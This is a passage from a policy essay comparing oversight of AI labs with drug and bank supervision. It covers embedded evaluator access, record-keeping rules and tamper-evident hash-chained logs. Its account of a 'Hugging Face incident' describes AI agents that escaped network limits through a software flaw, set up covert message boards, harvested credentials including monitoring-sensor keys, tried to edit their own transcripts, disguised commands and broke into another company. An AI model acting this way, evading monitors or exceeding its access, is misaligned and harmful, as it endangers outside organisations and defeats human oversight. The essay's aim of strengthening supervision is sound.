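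The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is more direct. European financial authorities can designate a technology supplier as critical if many financial firms depend on it and would struggle to replace it. A lead overseer can then demand the supplier's records, summon its representatives to explain them and inspect its business premises. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

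DORA also provides for access through contracts. When a bank relies on an outside supplier for a critical or important function, the contract must give both the bank and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit. A model provider that wants this business has to accept those terms. Juneja and Sane worry that a bank cannot inspect the model it rents. These rights partly address that concern, although a bank or supervisor that can inspect a model may still be unable to understand it.

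Both laws exist to protect the financial system, so neither can replace supervision of AI. But some of what a financial inspector examines would also matter to an AI supervisor. For example, the controls over who can log in to a provider's servers may protect both a bank's data and the model's weights.

### METR at Anthropic

Contracts have let some outsiders see more of an AI company than any of these laws expressly provides for. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how much an evaluator could do even before it had staff inside the company. Anthropic had argued in its report that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report, a draft internal review of it and sample data from Anthropic's tests. It also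 used a checklist to ask Anthropic to confirm assumptions on which the argument depended.

METR then asked Anthropic further questions in writing and in calls with staff. The questions covered how the company had checked the accuracy of its monitors, a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of a model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and the final version listed three, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them. Documents and questions can therefore improve a company's account of itself, but METR still depended on Anthropic to find the relevant material and answer accurately.

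In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like" access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. They can look for evidence themselves instead of only requesting it. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the publication of METR's findings. It is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

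Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges seems right about authority, because an agreement does not give METR a regulator's power to insist when Anthropic declines a request, or to stay if Anthropic ends the arrangement. The access may still be useful. Even before its staff moved in, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold.

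### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access varies with the task.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team is investigating whether models try to subvert measures meant to control them or their successors. OpenAI is giving the team selected models, including unreleased ones, and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training). According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the team also gets relevant training data, test results and monitoring records.

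METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results on tasks. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. It needs OpenAI's agreement to switch to another run that looks more worrying. Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

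Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full account of an evaluator's terms of access. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, at least one of which is for internal use only. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. They can also see selected alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and tests.

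OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's and expects broader access in a follow-up in early 2027.

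Assessors' conversations with staff are also limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, even if the employee approaches Apollo first. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

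This restriction matters more than a missing document would, because an engineer worried about a failed test may not want the company to know that they have spoken to an assessor. A bank, by contrast, has no say in which of its officers an examiner questions.

### What each level of access can answer

A public authority or evaluator should choose its level of access based on the question it is trying to answer. The table shows what an outsider could learn from each level and what would remain unknown.

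| Level of access | Questions it can answer | Questions it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts through the public API | Does the released product refuse a dangerous request? | Did the model refuse, or did a filter block it? What do unreleased models do? |
| Models without filters, with raw chains of thought | What would the model do if the filters failed? Does its written reasoning mention deceiving anyone? | Does the written reasoning show everything that drives its behaviour? |
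| Weights, with tools to retrain and look inside | Could a thief easily remove the refusals? Can another team reproduce a test exactly? | Which version and safeguards are customers using? What did training reward? |
| Checkpoints, training data and training code | When did a bad behaviour appear, and what may have encouraged it? | Did staff notice it, and what did they decide? |
| Logs, monitoring systems and hosting infrastructure | What did agents do inside the company? Were the safeguards on? | What happened where nobody kept a log? Why did managers accept a risk? |
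| Selected documents and arranged interviews | What does the company say it knew, and how does it justify its decisions? | What did the company leave out? |
| Employee-like access, with free conversation | What do staff worry about? Which records should an outsider ask for? | What has the company hidden from most of its own staff? |

The rows list different kinds of access, and having one does not necessarily provide what another would. In its 2025 review, METR read confidential documents and interviewed staff, which someone with only the model's weights could not do. But METR could not learn from those documents how a model would respond to a new test.

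The weights are also not always enough to test a product. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that an agent's abilities also depend on its harness, the software that connects the model to tools and manages its steps. According to EconoTimes, she believes a weaker model with a better harness can outperform a stronger one. An evaluator who has the weights but not the company's harness might therefore underestimate what the company's agents can do.

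The Hugging Face incident shows how the levels of access differ. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A tester with API access to OpenAI's released models would probably have seen no sign of it. The network logs recorded the unauthorised traffic, and transcripts from training might have shown the agents' messages to one another. According to Huxiu, outside experts found that OpenAI staff had noticed the unusual communication during testing in May and June but let training continue. An assessor who could talk freely to those staff might have learned of it without knowing which logs to check.

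More access also brings more risk, because anyone who can copy a model's weights could leak them or have them stolen. This is a reason for assessors to work on the company's systems instead of taking the model to their own. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that embedding assessors can provide deeper access under stronger security controls. It recommends starting with three areas: how a company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models behave as intended.

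### Consent, permanence and breadth

Under Article 92, the AI Office can get access to a model without the firm's consent, as bank examiners and drug inspectors can in their fields, but embedded evaluators need that consent. A government body also needs it if it has no legal power to demand access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examine Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The institute had worked with Anthropic on earlier evaluations, but this did not guarantee it access to the next model.

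The agreements are also short or easy to end. Transluce has six weeks at OpenAI and Apollo Research has four months, while bank examiners return for as long as a bank stays in business. A company under permanent supervision cannot wait for the assessors to leave. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least quarterly. Anthropic has promised METR ongoing access, which is closer to that recommendation, but Anthropic can withdraw the promise.

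The AI Office's legal power is permanent, but the office must state its purpose and reasons each time it uses that power. Unlike US banking law, Article 92 does not require regular examinations. The AI Office could probably justify frequent evaluations of the most capable models by citing systemic risk, but it would have to choose to do so and find the staff.

Of these arrangements, METR's access at Anthropic comes closest in breadth to a bank examiner's access to "all the affairs" of a bank. It is in some ways broader than a drug inspector's access because it includes research. Apollo Research's work at OpenAI is more like an inspection of the studies behind a drug application, because Apollo starts from specific claims and examines the evidence for them. A check this narrow can be more thorough, but it may miss a serious problem outside the agreed claims.

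A law could give examiners both the AI Office's power to demand access and the kind of access METR has at Anthropic. It would need to cover models in development and let examiners speak to staff without the company's approval and make repeat visits even if they have found no fault. One reason to run the voluntary pilots first is that nobody yet knows which kinds of access reveal the most, so a statute could lock in the wrong ones. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

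## Records and logs kept before anyone asks

Drug and bank regulators tell firms what to record long before anyone asks to see it, because even an examiner with full access can read only what someone wrote down. Suppose a model provider tested a model in March, disliked the result, changed the test and ran it again. In December an examiner asks how many times the company ran that test. If nobody had to record the first attempt, the engineers may have forgotten it, and the examiner will have no record to check.

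### The record of one drug batch

US drug rules require a manufacturer to keep a production record for every batch. The record begins as a checked copy of the master record, which sets out the product's ingredients, quantities and steps. Staff add the dates, the equipment they used, the lot number and weight of each ingredient, and the results of tests during production. For each significant step, they name the person who did it and the person who supervised or checked it.

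Staff must also compare the number of tablets they made with the number the ingredients should have yielded. If a batch should produce 2 million tablets and the packers count 1.9 million, an inspector can ask where the other 100,000 went. A machine may have crushed them, or someone may have thrown away tablets that failed a test. The manufacturer must investigate an unexplained discrepancy even after shipping the batch.

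The laboratory keeps its own records, which must contain complete data from every test, including the sample, the method, the instrument's readings, the calculations and the name of the person who did the work. A second person then reviews the original records.

"Complete" records include results the company would rather not have. The FDA's 2018 guidance, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP*, explains the binding rules and tells laboratories to keep failing results, suspect results and obvious errors. A company can leave a result out of its decision about a batch only if it documents a sound scientific reason, and even then the result stays in the batch record. Otherwise a laboratory could repeat a test until the batch passed, which the FDA calls "testing into compliance". A bad batch with a one-in-five chance of passing any single test has about a two-in-three chance of passing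 at least one of five.

The FDA expects data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, which it abbreviates as ALCOA. Suppose a chemist weighs a tablet at 10:15 and the balance reads 251 milligrams. The entry is attributable if it shows which chemist did the weighing, and legible if other people can read it years later. It is contemporaneous if the chemist records the weight at 10:15 instead of reconstructing it that evening. The original is the balance's printout, or a true copy of it. The entry is accurate if it gives the weight the balance measured. Staff may not write a result on a scrap of paper, copy it into a notebook and throw the scrap away, because this would leave nothing to check the copy against.

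For some instruments, the laboratory has to keep the electronic file and its metadata (details such as the time, the user and the instrument), not just a printout. A chromatograph, for example, separates the substances in a sample and draws a peak for each one. A chemist can reprocess the file to make a peak look smaller, and a printout would show only the version the chemist chose to print.

A drug manufacturer must generally keep batch records for at least a year after the batch expires. For a tablet with a three-year shelf life, this means about four years from production, so the records should still exist if a patient who takes one just before it expires falls ill.

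### Who may change a drug record

Part 11 of the FDA's regulations, which dates from 1997, sets the conditions under which electronic records and signatures can replace paper. One condition is an audit trail, in which the computer automatically records the time of every entry, change and deletion. A change must not hide what was there before, and the company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record itself.

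Suppose a tablet must contain at least 95 per cent of its labelled dose. A chemist measures 94 per cent, reprocesses the file and gets 96. The audit trail should show both results, the chemist's name, the times and the settings. The laboratory should also have written down why it reprocessed the file. A reviewer might accept the reason, but would at least know about the first result.

The FDA said in 2003 that it would use discretion in enforcing Part 11's audit trail requirement while it re-examined the regulation. It continued to enforce the underlying drug rules, which require complete records and limit who can change them. So in practice, the obligation to keep an audit trail comes partly from these older rules.

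The reliability of an audit trail also depends on who controls it. The FDA recommends that the system's administrator, who can alter files and settings, not be someone responsible for the content of the records. It objects to shared logins for anyone who can change data, because they don't show who made a change. For paper records, it suggests numbering sets of blank forms and counting them again afterwards, so that staff can notice if one is missing. The FDA has sent warning letters about problems that include companies disabling audit trails at the time of an inspection, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2018).

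The people who review a record are supposed to review its audit trail too, and must do so before the company releases the batch. The duty extends to informal messages used in place of a formal record. If a manager approves a batch by email, the email is a manufacturing record that an inspector may read. A model provider's equivalent would be a chat message approving the release of a model.

### Tracing a bank's reported figure to a loan

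Every federally insured US bank files a Call Report each quarter, a standard set of accounts that includes its balance sheet, income and loans by type. One schedule divides troubled loans into those 30 to 89 days overdue, those at least 90 days overdue on which the bank still counts interest as income, and those on which it has stopped counting interest because it doubts the borrower will repay. Since all banks use the same definitions, a supervisor can compare one with another.

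The instructions also require a bank to keep the signed report, its working papers and its supporting documents for three years. Without the working papers and supporting documents, an examiner could not check the totals in the report.

Suppose the bank in the earlier example reports $1.2 million of overdue loans on commercial property. The working papers should list the loans that make up this total, with an account number for each. An examiner can pick a loan, look up its payment history and read the contract to check that the loan is real and the bank has the amount right.

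It would not find the hotel loan, which the bank kept renewing so that it never became overdue. To catch that error, the examiner has to work in the opposite direction, starting with the hotel's file and checking where its loan appears in the Call Report. The file shows that the hotel cannot pay its interest, so the loan probably belongs with those on which the bank has stopped counting interest.

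A supervisor of model providers would need to trace records in both directions too. It could start from a published test score, look for the model's answers, and check that they were marked correctly. It could also start from a list of every test the company ran and look for results missing from the published report. The second check is impossible if the company kept records only of the tests it published.

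### What model providers must record now

The EU's AI Act sets different duties for models and for the systems people build with them. A model might power a chatbot, a coding agent and a tool that ranks job applicants. The company that made the model has one set of record-keeping duties, and another set will apply to the ranking tool because the Act treats it as high-risk.

The duties on models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they cover models trained with more than about 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the computing power at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers to keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Most open-source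 models are exempt, but not those with systemic risk.

*Annex XI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents, including the model's architecture, its training methods, the reasons for key design choices, the sources of the data, and the amount of computing power used in training. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must also describe its evaluation strategies and results and, where applicable, its attempts to make the model misbehave.

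These documents resemble a drug's master record more than a batch record. An examiner can learn from them how the company trains and tests a model in general. To check whether the company followed its own description, the examiner would also need a time-stamped entry for each training run or test, which the Act does not expressly require.

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) adds detail for companies that choose to sign it. They promise to keep old versions of their documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market, control the documentation's integrity, and protect it from "unintended alterations". That phrase doesn't clearly cover an employee who deliberately falsifies a record, so a rule like the one for drug manufacturers on who may edit which records would be clearer.

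The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers models with systemic risk. For ten years after release, signatories keep detailed descriptions of their safeguards and of the evaluations the chapter requires. They also track key decisions about risk, though they may wait until the AI Office asks before gathering this material in one place. Waiting is reasonable if the records already exist, but it makes gaps harder to notice before the request arrives.

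Under the same chapter, signatories are expected to record the dates of a serious incident, the chain of events, the model involved, the response and an analysis of the root cause. They must keep this information for at least five years. These records are closer to a batch record, but they cover only events the company has already recognised as serious.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the systems operate. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, the log must include the times of use, the database used, the inputs that produced a match and the people who verified the result. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must generally keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

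After this year's amendments, these logging duties will begin on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Even then, a company won't have to log its internal agents merely because someone else builds a hiring tool with its model.

American state AI laws mainly cover published frameworks and incident reports. California also requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the information it removed for five years. This preserves the full document but not necessarily the test data behind it.

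None of these rules expressly requires a provider to record training runs that never led to a product, keep records of tests it abandoned halfway, or log everything its agents do inside the company. Nor do they require an audit trail that the research team cannot edit. The AI Office can demand additional information it needs to assess compliance, under the European Commission's *Article 91*, but it cannot obtain a log that the company never kept.

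### A minimum record

After the Hugging Face incident, METR listed questions that an outside investigation of a misbehaving agent should answer. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they include which models took part, which safeguards were active, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. A company can answer these questions reliably only if it made the relevant records at the time.

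The table lists a proposed minimum set of records, chosen by analogy with drug and bank rules. The last column shows who could alter each record if the company took no precautions.

| Record | What to write down at the time | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Starting model, data, code version, what the training rewarded, computing power, dates, and why the run ended | The engineers on the run and the administrators of the computers |
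| Model versions | A digital fingerprint of the weights, the training run that produced them, and every change since | Staff who manage the stored weights |
| Evaluations, including discarded ones | A number issued before the test starts, the model version, settings, full transcripts, scores, and the reason for discarding any result | The evaluation team, and possibly the model under test |
| Safeguard changes | What changed, when, who asked for it, who approved it, and how they tested it | Engineers with permission to change the safeguards |
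| Internal deployments | Which version, which team, what tools and permissions it has, and who monitors it | The team using the model, if it writes the entry itself |
| Agent actions | Every command, network request and message, with the time and the identity of the agent | Infrastructure administrators, and the agent if it can reach the log |

Numbering each evaluation before it starts is based on the FDA's numbered forms. If the company has results for evaluations 41, 42 and 44, an examiner can ask what happened to 43. This works only if staff cannot start an evaluation without a number, so the software that runs the evaluations should issue it.

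A company should also separate the people who create records from those who control the logging system. Researchers need to be able to add entries and corrections, but they don't need permission to delete old ones. The logging team should preferably not report to the manager whose project it records.

An AI agent may try to alter the record of its own actions, a problem that drug plants do not have with their laboratory instruments. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had researched how to edit their own transcripts. The agents wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would read the transcripts to check whether they had cheated. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had disguised one command as another, always on a small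 scale.

OpenAI's technical report states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two findings are compatible if the investigators had a different copy of the logs. Either way, the computer that records an agent's actions should sit outside the environment where the agent can run commands, and the agent should be unable to cross that boundary. Agents in the same incident read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for sensors in the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

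The incident also involved a login that OpenAI had given to many agents for Artifactory, the internal service from which they downloaded software. No one could tell from the login alone which agent had done something, and the FDA objects to shared logins in laboratories for the same reason. OpenAI removed the shared login from new research work in early July.

A record of decisions would be a useful addition. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that before a company acts, it write down who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. If staff add an objection afterwards, the record shows that someone disagreed but not that the disagreement could have changed anything.

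Recording every small experiment in this detail would be excessive. A sensible rule might require the full record for large training runs and for any agent that can reach a network, and a single line for the rest. The threshold should not depend on whether the company plans to sell the model. The model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face incident was for internal research only, but OpenAI described it as comparable in scale to one of its released models.

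### A log that reveals later changes

Even with separate administrators, someone at the company will be able to rewrite the log. A tamper-evident log lets the supervisor detect this by holding one short number. The supervisor could also hold a copy of everything, but it would then have an enormous collection of company secrets to protect.

The method uses a hash function, which turns any record into a number of fixed length. The same record always gives the same number, and changing one character gives a different one. Write r(i) for the i-th record and H for the hash function. The log calculates a hash for each entry from the record and the previous hash:

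h(i) = H(h(i-1), r(i))

Each hash therefore depends on every record before it. The company sends the latest hash to the supervisor, perhaps once a day.

A toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the new record, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. Suppose a company runs four tests of 1,000 dangerous requests each, and the model complies with 12, 85, 9 and 11 of them. Starting from 1, the first hash is 31 × 1 + 12 = 43. For the second, 31 × 43 + 85 = 1,418, which leaves a remainder of 421. Someone later changes the 85 to an 8.

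| Entry | Original record | Original hash | Edited record | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 43 | 12 | 43 |
| 2 | 85 | 421 | 8 | 344 |
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 9 | 703 |
| 4 | 11 | 89 | 11 | 867 |

If the editor leaves the old hashes in place, anyone who repeats the calculation will find that the second entry's hash should be 344, not 421. A careful editor would recalculate every later hash, and the company's log would then look consistent. But its final hash would be 867, which wouldn't match the 89 that the supervisor has already received.

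The toy function is too weak for real use, because an editor could restore the final hash to 89 by also changing the fourth record to 230. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which are designed to make it infeasible to find a replacement record with the same hash.

A mismatch shows that the log has changed, but not why. A faulty disk or a dishonest manager could cause one. If the supervisor has only the final hash, it also can't tell which entry changed. A supervisor that had received a hash after every entry would see the first mismatch at entry 2 and could ask for a backup from that day. A company can still rewrite anything it has entered since it last sent a hash, so frequent hashes also leave less time for editing.

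The chain cannot prove that an entry was true or that nothing was left out. If the evaluation team had typed 8 from the start, the supervisor would have received 867 and the log would pass every later check. If the team had never entered the second test, its log would be 12, 9 and 11, which ends in a valid 736.

Automatic entries and numbers issued in advance make both kinds of deception harder, but catching them may take evidence from outside the log. The chain forces a company to commit to its account early, when staff may not know which test result will look bad months later.

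### Storage cost, privacy and trade secrets

The text agents produce is cheap to store, though companies could object that there is too much of it to keep. If an agent's transcript takes up 4 megabytes, roughly 700,000 words, a million transcripts would take up 4 terabytes and cost $100 a month to store at $25 per terabyte. A billion would cost $100,000 a month, a small expense for a company that trains the largest models.

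Copies of a model take up more space. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. Saving a copy every hour for 90 days would produce 2,160 copies, which would fill more than 4,000 terabytes. A rule could require the company to keep the copies it evaluated or used, and only a hash of each of the others. The hash would identify a copy if it turned up later, but nobody could test a copy the company had deleted.

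Privacy is a more serious objection. An agent working inside a company may read employees' emails or customers' files, and its log would then contain them. EU data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. A fixed retention period would help, but if it were very short, logs would be deleted before anyone knew they were needed. In the Hugging Face incident, agents left their first known file on Artifactory on 20 April, and OpenAI discovered the connection three months later. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the earliest records by then.

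A company can delete personal details without breaking a hash chain. It stores the details separately, combines them with a random number so that nobody can work them out by guessing, and puts only the resulting hash in the chain. When the retention period ends, it deletes the details and the random number and logs the deletion. The chain still passes its checks, and the supervisor can see that an entry existed but can no longer read the deleted details.

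Logs can also contain information that could harm other people. Agents in the incident posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials to their message board, so a complete log of the board would include them. The company should mask or revoke any credentials it finds, and few people should be able to read the unmasked log.

This is also a reason to be careful with a proposal from Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, he wants the law to require companies to publish traces showing what engineers asked for and what agents did. Publication would let many more people look for problems, but the traces might teach attackers new methods. Keeping the full record for supervisors and publishing an edited one seems safer.

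Trade secrets matter most for training records, which could show a competitor how to build a better model. But a company can be required to keep a record without having to publish it. A hash reveals practically nothing about the record behind it, and examiners could read the record itself at the company. OpenAI's arrangement with outside investigators shows that this can work. The company gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand unredacted transcripts to analyse, but let them publish only thirty excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning.

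### What OpenAI's staff saw before the breach

OpenAI had enough records to reconstruct much of the Hugging Face incident afterwards, and its staff saw several of the warning signs as they happened. The company's technical report gives the sequence of events.

In May, agents in training runs began leaving files on Artifactory as messages to one another. One agent asked others to upload a file it needed. On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

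On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents in ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. They recognised that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

A week later, the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. Responders found an unauthorised account and signs that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They took Artifactory offline and blocked the flaw that had allowed this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

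Security tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the following day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's staff did not connect the attack to their own agents until 20 July, after another alert. Credentials in files the agents had stored elsewhere matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

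More logging alone would probably not have prevented this. The team in May and the responders in June had seen the message board, but that knowledge did not reach the people who needed it in July. The drug rules address a similar problem by requiring an investigation to cover other batches that the same fault may have affected. If OpenAI had followed such a rule, it would have checked its other training runs and tests after the sighting in May.

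Drug companies also cannot release a batch until the quality unit has reviewed its records. An equivalent rule at OpenAI would have barred tests from resuming on 7 July until someone outside the research team had reviewed the logs and all related alerts. The review might have revealed the message board to the leaders in time. It might also have failed, since the responders in June knew what the agents were doing and still saw no need to stop them. A decision record would at least have shown who gave that advice and why.

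Anthropic's logs also contained incidents that nobody had noticed. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic could find these cases because it had kept the transcripts, but it needed a reason to search them.

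Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, more than any person could read, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 worth of API credits, far more than it would cost to store the material. Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked some of the work, The Record reported. A supervisor would therefore need suitable models of its own, and people who can check the models' conclusions.

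OpenAI has since expanded its use of AI monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying. In the most severe cases, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but OpenAI made the estimate after learning what to look for. In October, METR reported that two outside researchers had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

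A supervisor could test whether people act on the logs by asking how much time passed between each warning and the decision that followed. At OpenAI, about eight weeks passed between the sighting in late May and the day staff linked their agents to the attack.

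## When a firm cannot answer the question

Even a firm with good logs will sometimes tell its supervisor that it cannot answer a question. Suppose an examiner asks a bank how much it would lose if a certain hotel group went bankrupt tomorrow. The bank may know the figure and not want to disclose it. It may have lent to the group through five subsidiaries that record the group's name differently, and need three weeks to add up the loans. It may never have recorded which hotels the group owns. Or it may have every record and still be unable to say, because the loss depends on what the hotels would sell for in a crisis, which nobody can predict reliably.

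How a supervisor should respond depends on why the bank can't answer. A fine may get the bank to give an answer it is withholding, but it can't produce a record that nobody made. If the answer is scattered across the bank's systems, the bank needs better systems, which can take years to build. If nobody knows how to answer the question, the supervisor has to decide what the bank may do in the meantime.

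### Telling a refusal from a real gap

A firm with something to hide has a reason to claim that it doesn't know, because ignorance sounds more innocent than refusal. A supervisor can make this harder by asking the firm to describe its search. In the hotel example, the examiner could ask which systems staff searched, under which names, and when they expect to have a fuller answer. A bank that really searched can answer easily, and the examiner can repeat the search to check whether a bank has invented the details.

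Some refusals have a legitimate reason that the law can remove. A bank may fear that if it shows examiners its lawyers' advice, people suing the bank will be able to demand it too. Section 1828(x) of the U.S. Code's banking title lets a bank share confidential legal advice with its regulator without losing its right to withhold that advice from everyone else. A model provider whose lawyers have investigated an escaped agent may have the same fear, and a law on AI could give it the same protection.

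EU courts have set a different limit in competition cases. A company must provide facts and existing documents, but it does not have to give answers that admit it broke the law. A similar limit probably applies to questions from the AI Office.

### Answers scattered across a bank's systems

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, many banks could not quickly work out how much it owed them. The Basel Committee, in which bank supervisors from the major economies agree on common standards, responded in January 2013 with principles that bankers call BCBS 239. They cover "risk data aggregation", or collecting figures about risk from all parts of a bank and adding them up correctly. Eleven principles are for banks and three are for supervisors, and the largest banks had three years to comply (Kutler, 2026, *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete*).

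A bank should be able to produce accurate and complete totals for the whole group fast enough to be useful in a crisis, and to answer questions that nobody anticipated. A bank that reports its lending by country every month may still struggle if a supervisor asks about its loans to hotels in one flooded valley.

The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) assessed 31 of the world's largest banks using data from June 2022, more than six years after the deadline. Only two fully complied with all the principles, and no principle had been fully implemented by every bank. The count of two makes the banks look somewhat worse than they were, because it excludes any bank with even minor work left on one principle. Most marks were for full or large compliance. But the average mark for timeliness had fallen since 2019, perhaps partly because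 some supervisors had started examining banks more closely.

The Basel Committee blamed fragmented computer systems, manual work and boards that paid too little attention and often underfunded the repairs. It encouraged supervisors to hold more "fire drills", in which a bank must produce figures as if in an emergency, and to consider requiring extra capital from banks with long-standing problems. Its next statement, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), described continuing challenges but set no new expectations. In April 2026 Kutler reported that the work was still incomplete and that the European Central Bank had made it a supervisory priority.

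A supervisor could also run a fire drill at a model provider, asking it to list within a day every internal agent that had internet access on a given date. The company might fail even if it had all the information. OpenAI's leaders, for example, didn't learn what their own staff had seen in May and June.

### Citigroup's orders

Repairs can take years even when a regulator orders them. In October 2020 the OCC fined Citibank, Citigroup's main bank, $400 million and ordered it to fix its risk management, data governance and internal controls. The Federal Reserve issued a related order to Citigroup. Citibank also had to get the OCC's agreement before making significant acquisitions, which gave it a reason to finish the work.

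In July 2024 both agencies concluded that progress had been too slow, particularly on data quality. The OCC fined Citibank another $75 million and the Federal Reserve fined Citigroup $60.6 million. Together the fines equaled about four days of the group's 2024 profit. The OCC also amended its 2020 order to require Citibank to show that it was devoting enough money and staff to the repairs. In December 2025 the OCC withdrew this amendment but left the original order in place, more than five years after issuing it.

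The Federal Reserve had also criticised Citigroup for lacking compensating controls, which are extra checks that limit the harm from bad data until a bank can repair it. For example, a bank that cannot trust its automatic total of a customer's loans might require a senior manager to approve any new loan to that customer. A model provider that could not say which of its agents had internet access might have to turn it off for all of them until it had a reliable list. This would protect other companies in the meantime.

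### A duty to be able to answer

If a bank fails, the FDIC needs to know how much of each customer's money it insures. Part 370 of the FDIC's regulations requires banks with at least two million deposit accounts to prepare for that question by having a computer system that can calculate the amounts within 24 hours of failure.

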